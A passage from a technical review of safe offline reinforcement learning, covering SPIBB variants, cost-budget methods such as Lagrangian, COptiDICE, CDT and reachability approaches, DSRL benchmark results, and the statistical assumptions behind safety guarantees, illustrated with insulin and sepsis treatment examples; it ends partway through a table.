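A strict threshold treats an action with 19 cases completely differently from one with 21. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes instead allow small changes everywhere, as long as in each state

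Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where b is the baseline, e(s, a) is larger for actions with fewer cases, and the user chooses ε.

In the vasopressor example, let e be 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases, and let ε be 0.1. The algorithm can then move 44 per cent of patients from no drug to the low dose, or 25 per cent from no drug to the high dose. Moving patients to the high dose has the larger estimated gain, so the share given that dose rises from 5 to 30 per cent, a change strict SPIBB would not have made. If the high dose really saves only half the patients who receive it, survival falls by 2.5 percentage points.

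The paper described the method as provably safe, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof rests on an assumption that often fails, namely that uncertainty grows on average by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. If an action leads to two states equally often, each state has about half as many recorded visits as the action, so the uncertainty is about 1.41 times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. On the random problems used in the original experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

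They repaired the method by requiring the new policy, in every state, to choose actions that had at least as high an average return under the baseline, measured directly from the recorded episodes. The loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible return in absolute value. The proof also assumes that the recorded returns for each state-action pair are independent.

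They tested how much data a meaningful guarantee needs on a simulated boat that earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions. The baseline policy earns 29.5 and the best policy 43.1, and they required a guarantee that the new policy would lose no more than 8. They calculated that ordinary SPIBB would need 1,832,114 visits to each state-action pair, though their formula gives about 2.07 million at the stated δ of 0.05. They left SPIBB out of this test because it would always have returned the baseline.

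With 5,000 recorded steps, the repaired method hardly changed the policy, and the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs averaged 29.6. With a million steps, that average rose to 32.1 with Hoeffding's inequality and 35.4 with the Maurer and Pontil inequality, which accounts for the observed variance. The bound stayed at 21.5 in both cases. It held in every run, so it was probably looser than necessary.

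When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance alone, another soft version performed best in the SPIBB family. It limits only increases in the probability of uncertain actions, and it has no proof of safety. Methods that penalise uncertain actions tended to perform better on average, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst runs, especially with little data.

### Several objectives at once

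Satija and colleagues developed MO-SPIBB, which extends the soft version to problems with several returns. The user gives each return a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. It also requires the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on each return, up to a margin, so that badly chosen weights do not lead it to sacrifice one return for another. Adding returns barely widens the bounds, because the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

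MO-SPIBB already includes a condition like the one Scholl and colleagues later added, but it estimates the baseline's returns from the model. Scholl and colleagues used recorded returns because they knew of no way to apply Hoeffding's inequality to the model's estimates. The MO-SPIBB guarantee may also require recorded returns.

In a simulation, an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid quickly without stepping into pits. Satija and colleagues used 100 random grids with various baselines and weights, and set δ to 0.1. An algorithm that maximised only the weighted sum often made one of the two returns worse, however much data it had. With a suitable ε, MO-SPIBB made a return worse in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and improved the weighted sum more than a version based on importance sampling.

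They also applied the method to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, using 750 states and 25 treatments as in the AI Clinician. One return was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points each time the policy chose a treatment given fewer than ten times in that state in the training data. The table gives doubly robust estimates from held-out patients, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

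| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival weight only, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival weight only, MO-SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal weights, no constraints | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal weights, MO-SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

A survival return of 97.7 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care. That policy also used rare treatments twice as much as the clinicians did, so chance results in small groups probably inflated this estimate too. With the same weights, MO-SPIBB stayed close to the clinicians' practice, and its estimated gain of 1.3 points corresponds to less than one extra survivor per hundred patients.

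Satija and colleagues also looked at how often the policies recommended vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave none. An algorithm that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of those 722 states, often in large doses. Two MO-SPIBB policies recommended them in 93 and 134.

This reduction is weaker evidence for the constraints than it seems. Both MO-SPIBB policies gave weight to the penalty for rare treatments, unlike the algorithm they were compared with. With equal weights, the constrained and unconstrained policies have almost the same scores, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the difference. No patient was treated using these policies, and Satija and colleagues warn against taking the results to mean that the policies are ready for intensive care.

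The penalty worked better than deleting rare treatments from the data. Deleting every treatment with fewer than 100 cases in a state reduced the ordinary algorithm's survival return to 11.3, compared with about 66 for the clinicians. Keeping the data and penalising those treatments gave a return of 86.8.

### Pooling cases that share a probability

A user who knows that some probabilities are the same in different states can pool the data from those states. Suppose a pump fails with the same unknown probability at each of 40 settings, and the record has five cases for each setting. With a threshold of 100 cases, ordinary SPIBB would treat all 40 settings as uncertain. The method in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) would pool the 200 cases and could optimise all 40 settings.

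They also remove actions that can't be part of a best policy. An action can be ruled out without data if its best possible return is lower than the return another action guarantees. A more exact version of this check proved impractical. One program took six hours to determine that it could not remove a single action in a 25-state problem, and another gave no answer within 12 hours.

In tests with 1,024 runs per problem and thresholds of 200 or 1,000, pooling or removing actions reduced the data needed by up to a factor of about 100. But with pooling, one unlucky estimate affects every state that shares it. In three of the five test problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced these shortfalls.

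Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses were within the guaranteed limit. But with a threshold of 200, the limit for 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors was about 41. If each round is worth one point, this is more than the difference between winning and losing every round.

Pooling could help in medicine if a drug had the same effect in many groups of patients, but a clinician would have to know that beforehand. If the effect differs, the pooled estimate will be wrong for some groups, and the larger count will hide the error.

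### Barring unsafe actions

Copying the baseline policy is safe only if that policy is safe. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) therefore add a shield, which bars actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Most earlier shields needed a model of the risks. They instead estimate the probabilities from the logged data, though the user must still specify the unsafe states, the goal states and the possible transitions.

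The algorithm puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. From these intervals, it computes each action's worst-case probability of failing to reach a goal state safely, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. It bars the action if this probability is too high, for example 20 per cent or more. Finally, it removes the barred actions from the baseline, divides their probability equally among the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

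Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size and thresholds from 3 to 7. They estimated the baseline from the data each time. Shielding generally improved both average performance and the worst 1 per cent of runs when there was little data, but made little difference with large datasets. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

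As with SPIBB, the proof needs far more data than the experiments used. The intervals extend √(ln(2/δ′)/2n) on either side of the estimate, where δ′ is the total permitted risk divided by the number of possible transitions. With 800 transitions and a total risk of 0.1, an action with fewer than five cases gets intervals that cover every possible probability. Narrowing them to 5 percentage points on either side takes about 1,900 cases. With less data, some states may have no action that passes. The algorithm then allows the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

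Dividing the barred probability equally can also defeat the purpose of SPIBB. Suppose the shield in the vasopressor example bars giving no drug but allows both doses. The 70 per cent probability of giving no drug is split equally between the doses, so the high dose rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Because the high dose has only ten recorded cases, SPIBB treats it as uncertain and copies the 40 per cent. Dividing the barred probability only among well-recorded actions would avoid this, as long as the shield allows at least one of them in that state.

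## Learning under a cost budget

A hospital may want a fixed limit on harm, such as an average of at most 15 minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL, instead of a comparison with its current policy. The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The aim is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ

where R(π) is the policy's expected return, C(π) its expected total cost and κ (kappa) the budget. The methods below try to do this from logged data alone. Most of them use neural networks, and researchers test them mainly on simulated robots and cars.

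### From a budget to a penalty

The usual approach turns the budget into a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts. It starts from the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − κ)

where the multiplier λ is at least zero. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value of L over all λ is R(π), at λ = 0. If a policy is over budget, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. The policy whose smallest L is largest is therefore the solution to the constrained problem.

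The algorithm can also work in the opposite order, finding the best policy for each λ and then the λ for which that best value is smallest. Both orders give the same answer if the algorithm may mix policies at random and at least one policy costs less than the budget. The second order is more practical, because for a fixed λ the search for a policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. After each round of learning, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

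new λ = max(0, λ + η × (estimated cost − κ))

where η (eta) is a small step size. While the estimated cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and the next policy is more cautious. When the cost is below the budget, λ falls.

Suppose a clinic has two policies and a cost budget that averages 15 minutes a day. The cautious policy has a return of 0.60 and takes 5 minutes a day, while the bold one has a return of 0.70 and takes 30. The bold policy exceeds the budget, while the cautious one leaves 10 minutes unused. If the clinic uses the bold policy on a random 40 per cent of days and the cautious one on the rest, the average time is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 minutes and the average return is 0.64, the highest these two policies can achieve within the budget.

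The two policies have equal penalised returns when 0.60 − 5λ = 0.70 − 30λ, or λ = 0.004. Below that value the algorithm picks the bold policy, which raises λ until the cautious policy has the higher penalised return and λ falls again. The algorithm keeps switching in this way, and over many rounds it picks the bold policy about 40 per cent of the time. If it returns only its latest policy, that may be the bold one, which uses twice the budget.

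The clinic also has to decide whether to draw a policy once for each patient or once a day. If it draws once for each patient, the average cost is still 15 minutes, but 40 per cent of patients average 30 minutes a day.

### Why the learner has to stay near the data

In practice the algorithm has only estimates of return and cost. A neural network gives an estimate for every possible action, but its estimates for actions that never appear in the data are guesses. Each estimate also depends on estimates for later steps, so errors spread. A learner that chooses the actions with the best estimates tends to choose ones whose estimates are too favourable.

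Errors in cost estimates are especially harmful. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, point out that inaccurate reward estimates can still be useful if they rank actions correctly, whereas staying within a budget depends on the actual value of the cost estimate. If the network estimates the bold policy's cost at 12 minutes instead of 30, the policy appears to be within budget, λ falls to zero, and the algorithm does not move away from that policy. If the network overestimates the cost of every policy, λ keeps rising and the learner becomes far too cautious.

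Deep learning methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, much as SPIBB does using counts. A common method penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action in the same state. Another estimates values only for recorded actions.

This helps only if the recorded behaviour was safe. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 small random problems with a cost budget of 0.1 and gave each method between 10 and 2,000 episodes. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, a version of SPIBB with a multiplier stayed closer to the budget than a learner with no safeguard, which far exceeded it when data were scarce. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, just over budget, both methods far exceeded the budget.

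### Alternating between learner and multiplier

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the multiplier with a standard offline learner. Their method, O3SRL, keeps a short list of possible multipliers, such as five values from 0 to 5, with a probability for each. In each round it draws one, replaces every recorded reward with

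r − λ × (c − (1 − γ)κ)

and trains the learner for ten small steps. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the budget over the steps, since its discounted sum is κ. The method then uses the learner's own value estimate to update the probabilities, which avoids a separate off-policy evaluation in every round. Multipliers that give a low penalised value become more likely, so large ones gain probability when the policy overspends.

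Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds comes close to the best mixture, given enough data, rounds and multipliers. Storing all those policies would take too much memory, so the practical version, which the proof does not cover, trains briefly in each round and returns only the last policy.

The user also has to set the largest multiplier on the list. In the theory, any positive maximum is enough, but in the two-policy example a maximum of 0.002 would leave the bold policy permanently ahead. The experiments show the same problem. On a task where a simulated drone flies in a circle, with a budget of 5, a maximum of 2 led to a cost 13 times the budget. The cost fell to 0.23 times the budget with a maximum of 5 and to zero with a maximum of 10. As the maximum rose, the return fell from 0.79 to 0.49 and then 0.37, on a scale where 1 is about the best in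 the data. A hospital without a simulator could not run this comparison to choose a maximum.

Adjusting the multiplier still has an advantage over fixing it. On the same task with a budget of 40, O3SRL achieved a return of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the best fixed multiplier that stayed within budget.

### Correcting how often a policy visits each state

COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, chooses how often each state and action should occur and derives the policy from that. Let d(s, a) be the share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The policy's average reward is then

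Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a)

and its average cost has the same form. Averaging the shares of two policies therefore averages their rewards and costs, and a single policy that randomises its actions can produce those averaged shares. In this form the best mixture is an ordinary solution, with no need to switch between policies.

The shares must be consistent, meaning the time spent in each state must match how often the policy starts there or arrives from other states. The method also penalises shares that differ from those in the record. It uses the ratio w = d / d_D, where d_D is the share in the record, so w = 2 means the new policy should take an action in a state twice as often as in the record. Importance sampling multiplies together one ratio for every step of an episode, but w applies to a single visit, so it doesn't grow with episode length in the same way.

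For a given λ, the best w depends on

e(s, a) = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

where s′ is the next state and ν (nu) is a value the method learns for each state. If e is high, the action turned out better than expected after the penalty for cost, and w is large. If e is low enough, w is zero. The final policy imitates the recorded actions in proportion to their w.

A simple version of this method often exceeded the budget because its cost estimates were too low. Lee and colleagues therefore used a pessimistic estimate, which reweights the recorded transitions to make the estimated cost as high as possible while keeping the reweighted data within a set distance of the original. In the random problems where the behaviour policy exceeded the budget, only this version generally met it. However, the user sets the permitted distance directly, and it does not correspond to a chosen risk δ.

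### Sequence models with a cost target

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) chooses actions by predicting them, much as a language model predicts the next word. It trains on recorded episodes, learning to predict the next action from the recent states and actions and the return and cost still to come. After training, the user enters a desired return and a cost budget, and the model produces actions typical of episodes with those totals.

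Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this turns the budget into a target to hit when it should be a limit. Few recorded episodes have a cost close to the budget, so the model has few examples to learn from where a small error would put it over the budget.

One method discards every episode that went over budget and relabels the rest. With a budget of 20, it adds 15 to the remaining cost at every step of an episode that cost 5, so the relabeled cost starts at 20. The model then learns to associate a budget of 20 with every safe episode, including those that cost much less. The method met the budget on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks.

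Discarding whole unsafe episodes also loses their safe parts. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes joining such parts. That requires judging which parts lead to good outcomes, and according to the same paper, biased value estimates often make offline policies unsafe or too cautious.

### Aiming for safety in every state

A budget on average cost allows some violations. Reachability methods instead look for states from which a policy can avoid all future violations. They use the value

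V(s) = minimum over policies of the largest h(sₜ) at any future time t

where h is negative in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. If V(s) is zero or less, the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can stay safe from there on. A car speeding towards a wall has not yet hit anything, but its state is infeasible if it can no longer brake in time.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, which trains one network to estimate return and another to estimate hazard. The policy learns to increase return in feasible states and to reduce hazard in infeasible ones, while staying close to the recorded actions in both. FOCAL needs no multiplier to balance return against hazard because it never optimises both in the same state. When deployed, it generates several candidate actions,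 discards those it predicts to be unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated return. If it predicts that all of them are unsafe, it takes the least hazardous.

An earlier method, FISOR, divides the states in the same way but generates actions with a slower kind of model. It took about 18 seconds for 1,000 steps on one task, compared with 1.4 seconds for FOCAL. Both methods use limited data to learn which states are feasible, so a wrong hazard estimate can still allow an unsafe action.

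*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected total cost of zero. Costs can't be negative, so this rules out any violation. This requirement would be too strict for insulin dosing, since no treatment completely prevents low blood sugar.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to budgets above zero. The method tracks the remaining budget and removes any action that would exceed it even if all later decisions kept the cost as low as possible. If a patient has used 6 of 15 budgeted minutes, 9 remain, so the method would rule out a dose that leads to at least 12 more minutes on average.

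Random outcomes make this harder. Suppose 12 minutes remain in the budget and a dose is equally likely to lead to no further low or to 20 more minutes of it. The expected additional time is 10 minutes, so the dose is allowed, but after the bad outcome no action fits the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

### Results on the standard benchmark

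Most of these methods have results on DSRL, a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 simulated tasks and about 75,000 recorded episodes. Many tasks require a robot to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Others limit a robot's speed or the area it may move in, and nine involve driving. The original budgets ranged from 10 to 80, but recent comparisons often use tighter ones.

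The table shows the number of tasks on which each method exceeded the cost budget in three recent comparisons. The third comparison is from *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), and the last part of this section covers that paper's own method. BCQ-Lag adds a multiplier to a learner that stays near the data, and CPQ treats unrecorded actions as unsafe. LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a generative model of actions.

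| Method | Chemingui and colleagues: 8 tasks, budget 5 | Keswani and colleagues: 26 tasks, budget 5 or 10 | Haroon and Fleming: 15 tasks, budget 20 or 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating only episodes within budget | 7 | – | 3 |
| BCQ-Lag | – | 25 | – |
| CPQ | 3 | 14 | 11 |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 24 | 13 |
| CDT | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| LSPC | – | 11 | – |
| FISOR | 2 | 0 | – |
| O3SRL | 0 | – | – |
| FOCAL | – | 0 | – |
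| Certified safety curation | – | – | 3 |

The newest methods do much better than the older ones, but each team ran its own comparison, and results for the same method differ. On a task where a ball must run between two boundaries, with a budget of 5, FISOR used 1.28 times the budget in tests by Chemingui and colleagues and none of it in tests by Keswani and colleagues. On the equivalent drone task, it used 2.52 and 0.55 times the budget, respectively.

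In the first two comparisons, a task counts as safe if the average cost of three separately trained policies is within budget. The average can hide a policy that exceeds the budget, and a hospital that trained only one policy could end up with that one. For O3SRL on the drone task, the average cost was 0.68 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the policies must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the budget. For FOCAL on one navigation task, the average was 0.65 and the standard deviation 1.10, so one policy must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the budget.

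This benchmark measures whether policies meet a budget, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Each result in the first two comparisons is an average over 60 simulated episodes, which puts no upper limit on the probability that a policy learned from another record will exceed the budget. The researchers also found out which policies were safe by running them, which a hospital can't do with patients.

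The benchmark's datasets are also much larger than a patient's record. They average about 2,000 episodes per task, which is more than five years of data at one episode per day. To make the data varied, Liu and colleagues trained many policies under different budgets and removed near-duplicate episodes. When they gave the algorithms less data, the costs of most methods rose.

Recording errors can also make learned policies worse. When Liu and colleagues relabelled between 1 and 10 per cent of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and highly rewarding, some methods, CPQ in particular, earned much less reward and exceeded the cost budget by more. Learning from a glucose log that misses some lows could go wrong in the same way.

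### Certifying the training data

Certified safety curation, the method of Haroon and Fleming, adds a statistical test, but the test applies to the training data. It does not require a cost for every step:

1. Someone compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A neural network learns a safety score for each state from these comparisons.
2. The method ranks whole episodes by their average score.
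3. Someone checks 200 randomly chosen episodes and marks each as within or over budget.
4. The method tests larger and larger selections, from the top 15 per cent of episodes to the top 70 per cent, and stops at the first that fails. It keeps the last one that passed.
5. A policy learns to imitate the selected episodes.

The main experiments allowed at most 25 per cent of the selected episodes to be over budget, with δ = 0.1. Suppose the record has 2,000 episodes, of which 200 are checked. The top 15 per cent is 300 episodes, including about 30 of the checked ones. If 76 of the 300 were over budget, just above the limit, the chance of finding four or fewer among those 30 would be 8 per cent, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be 18 per cent. Only the first is below δ, so the selection passes if at most four of the 30 are over budget. These probabilities are exact because the checked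 episodes are a random sample from a finite record.

The method can test several selections without dividing δ among them, because it fixes their order in advance and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad selection only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

If more than a quarter of the episodes in a selection are over budget, the method is guaranteed to have at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying that selection, over the random choice of episodes to check. This guarantee does not limit the cost of the policy or mean that 90 per cent of certificates are correct. On one task with an ant-like robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1 per cent of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

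If no selection passes, the method reports this and returns a cautious selection without a certificate. It issued certificates on four of the 15 tasks, while its policies met the budget on 12. Imitating only the episodes within budget did equally well but required a label for every episode. Labelling every day is feasible for one patient with a year of data, so the method is more useful for large pooled records.

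A policy can exceed its cost budget even when most or all of the episodes it learned from were within budget. In a task with a swimming robot, the selection of training episodes had no certificate, but only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were over budget. The resulting policy still had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated only episodes within budget had a cost of 37. Imitation is imperfect, and small errors can lead a policy into situations that the selected episodes don't cover.

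Certified selections can still help other learners. On two navigation tasks, CDT exceeded its cost budget by nearly 50 per cent when it trained on the full data. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections for these and the other two certified tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget. With a looser limit of 40 per cent, at least one selection for every navigation task led CDT to exceed the budget. Haroon and Fleming generated all the comparisons and labels from the benchmark's cost function, so they have not shown how well the method works with human judgements.

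They also ran the finished policies and computed confidence bounds on their expected cost. For 10 of the 15 tasks, the bound was within budget in every training run. They estimated a 22 per cent chance that a single episode exceeds its budget, compared with 63 per cent for policies that imitate all the data. These bounds do apply to the finished policy, but computing them requires running it. A hospital with only logged data would need the held-out safety test described earlier, using off-policy estimates of cost.

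## What the guarantees assume, and the evidence from patients

The risk δ accounts only for the chance that the data are an unrepresentative sample. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how clinicians produced the data and how future patients will respond. If one of these assumptions is false, the true risk can be far above δ, and the algorithm's output may not show it.

### The clinicians' probabilities

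If doctors chose the recorded actions, a hospital has to estimate the probabilities that importance sampling needs, and errors in those estimates multiply over an episode. If clinicians gave the recommended dose half the time but the estimate is 45 per cent, each importance ratio is 11 per cent too large. After 14 four-hour blocks, the weight is 4.4 times its correct value. Self-normalising removes an error that all patients share, but not one that affects only the patients on one ward.

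More data reduces these errors, but it can't correct a wrong model of how clinicians decide. Suppose half the patients have a doctor who always gives a certain drug, and the other half have one who never does. A model that ignores earlier treatment will put the probability of receiving the drug at 50 per cent in every block, however large the record. For a policy that always gives the drug, the first doctor's patients then get a weight of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 over 14 blocks. The correct weight is 2, because half of all patients receive the drug throughout.

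In this case the hospital can fix the problem by letting the estimate depend on what the patient has already received. A doubly robust estimate also gives some protection, because it stays approximately right if either the probabilities or the model of patients' responses is right. The most reliable remedy is to have software choose at random among doses the clinician considers acceptable and log the probabilities it used.

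### Causes the record omits

The methods also assume that nothing outside the record influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Severity of illness is the usual culprit. In this invented example, a drug lowers mortality in severe and moderate cases alike, but doctors give it mostly to the severe ones:

| | Severe cases | Moderate cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 160 of 400 died (40%) | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 165 of 500 died (33%) |
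| No drug | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 90 of 500 died (18%) |

If the record omits severity, an algorithm has only the last column to work from, and the drug appears to nearly double mortality. A policy of never giving it has an estimated mortality of 18 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent under current practice. With 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent upper bound on that estimate is about 21 per cent, so the policy passes a safety test. In fact it would raise mortality to 30 per cent. With 100,000 patients, the upper bound would fall to 18.3 per cent, because more data tightens the bound without correcting the estimate.

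If the record includes severity, the same calculation within each group gives the correct 30 per cent. But doctors respond to many things they don't write down. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of the patient, and concludes that the assumption of no hidden causes is rarely true. Choosing randomly among acceptable treatments removes the problem, because severity then can't influence the choice. Without random choice, researchers can only calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain their result.

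### Treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave

If doctors never give beta-blockers to patients with severe asthma, no dataset, however large, can show how the drug would affect those patients. If the dataset also omits asthma, the gap can't be detected, because every recorded state will include some patients who took the drug. The usual remedy is to limit the new policy to treatments that clinicians have given in similar cases, as SPIBB does. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, limits its policy to levels of treatment intensity that doctors had used.

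Recording more about each patient makes hidden causes less likely, but it also leaves fewer patients who are alike. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups. The AI Clinician's 17,083 training patients would average about 17 per group, spread across 25 possible treatments.

More data helps with treatments that are merely rare, but the amount needed can be very large. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports that even a model fitted to clinicians' actions had an effective sample size of only 2.46 out of 500 patients. It also cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the figure was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. At that rate, an effective sample size of 100 would require about 76,000 admissions.

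### Dependence and drift

The confidence bounds assume that episodes are independent, but one day's return may depend on the last, because a patient with an infection may need more insulin for a week. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 120 days give about as much information as 40 independent days, and a t-test bound meant to fail 5 per cent of the time fails about 17 per cent of the time. Collecting more days makes the estimate more accurate but leaves the failure rate at about 17 per cent, because the formula still understates the margin by the same factor. Treating each week as one episode reduces the dependence, but 120 days then give only 17 episodes.

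Patients who share a doctor also tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose a hospital pools 1,000 patients from 20 doctors, and outcomes for the same doctor's patients have a correlation of 0.05. The record holds about as much information as 290 independent patients would. Adding more patients of the same 20 doctors could never raise that number above 400, so the hospital would need data from more doctors to exceed it.

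The guarantees also assume that the future resembles the past. But a teenager's insulin needs can change during puberty, and hospitals adopt new drugs and guidelines. Suppose a patient had lows on 2 per cent of days for 300 days and on 10 per cent of the 65 days since. The average for the whole year is 3.4 per cent, about a third of the present rate, and including more old data would make this bias worse. Using only the last 65 days avoids the bias but widens the margin. A clinic can also repeat the test regularly, with the adjustment to δ described earlier, and go back to the old policy if harm increases.

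### Outcomes and errors in the record

A policy can only improve outcomes that somebody measured. If the outcome is survival to 90 days, a patient who recovers fully counts the same as one with lasting brain damage. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, note that their hospital records lacked data on survivors' later cognitive and physical function. The only remedy is to measure the outcome that matters, or one that predicts it well.

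Outcomes may also be missing for reasons related to their value. Suppose a patient's glucose is low 5 per cent of the time. If the log captures 90 per cent of the other hours but only half of the low ones, because many of those occur during sleep, lows will make up 2.8 per cent of the log, and logging for longer would not change that figure.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) proposes a correction for such gaps. The correction had smaller errors than the alternatives at every sample size and amount of missing data tested. One test used complete records of 13,943 sepsis patients, in which the researchers hid between 20 and 80 per cent of the rewards. They therefore knew the pattern of the gaps, which hospitals usually don't know.

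Finally, the entries must be correct. Random errors tend to average out, but importance sampling can give a single bad entry a large influence on the estimate. In the earlier ten-step example, a matching episode has a weight of 1,024. If someone enters a return of 1 instead of 0 for one such episode, the average over 1,000 episodes rises by about 1.02, which is more than the whole range of possible returns. Capping weighted returns at 100 limits the increase to 0.1. A hospital could also check the episodes with the largest weights by hand.

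### Simulated patients

Simulators avoid most of these problems and let researchers measure a policy's effects directly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) tested three offline learners on the 30 virtual patients of the simulator family used in Thomas and colleagues' 2019 insulin experiment. The learners controlled basal insulin through a pump that received glucose sensor readings every three minutes. To stay near the data, BCQ generates actions that resemble recorded ones, CQL lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, and TD3-BC penalises departures from the recorded action.

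Offline learning kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best competing method. This added about 53 minutes a day in that range, with no increase in lows. The comparison was fairly demanding because it included a standard pump controller tuned separately for each patient. Offline learning also needed less than a tenth as much data as a trial-and-error method. According to a figure caption reproduced in The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers revolutionize Type 1 Diabetes management with AI*, TD3-BC overtook the standard controller with about 100 days of data.

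The study had no separate constraint on lows, so the reward had to discourage them. By its formula, a minute at 54 mg/dL has a penalty of 48, compared with 6.8 for a minute at 200 and 30 for a minute at 300. These penalties match clinical priorities much better than the reward in the 2019 experiment did. But the penalty is lowest at about 139, and a minute at a harmless 90 has a penalty of 9.9, more than a minute at 200. Discouraging lows through the reward again creates a preference for higher glucose.

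*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) does use a separate probabilistic constraint. Its method uses no past data and learns by trying doses on the patient, starting from a dose assumed to be safe, which may be zero. After each meal it updates two statistical models, one of peak glucose after a given dose and one of whether glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. It then picks the next dose from those that the second model predicts are safe by a sufficient margin.

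Each dose satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ if the second model's margins are wide enough. This assumes that the body responds smoothly enough to insulin, which may not hold for a patient whose response changes abruptly. In a simulation of ten adults eating three meals a day for three weeks, glucose fell just below 70 on five of 210 patient-days and never below 54. The result is encouraging, but the method requires experimenting on the patient, which methods that learn from logged data are meant to avoid.

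The most recent simulator study, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), covers intensive care. It fitted a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients' hospital records and held out 70 for testing. It based the reward on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24 (higher is worse). It measured safety as the share of time with blood lactate below 4 mmol/L, since high lactate is a sign that tissues lack oxygen.

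Average scores and safe time did not always agree. When a policy trained on groups of similar patients could choose how long to wait between treatment changes, its average SOFA score improved slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but safe time fell from 91.5 to 88.4 per cent. In a second set of simulated patients, with low blood pressure, one policy kept average pressure at 78 mmHg, within the target range of 65 to 80. High readings offset low ones in that average, and pressure was at or above 65 for only 53 per cent of the time.

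The offline results bear directly on safe policy improvement. Wang and colleagues trained two learners, DQN and a guarded version of CQL, on data from a policy that was already good, and tested them on ten held-out patients:

| Policy | Final SOFA score | Time with lactate below 4 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 5.16 | 100.0% |
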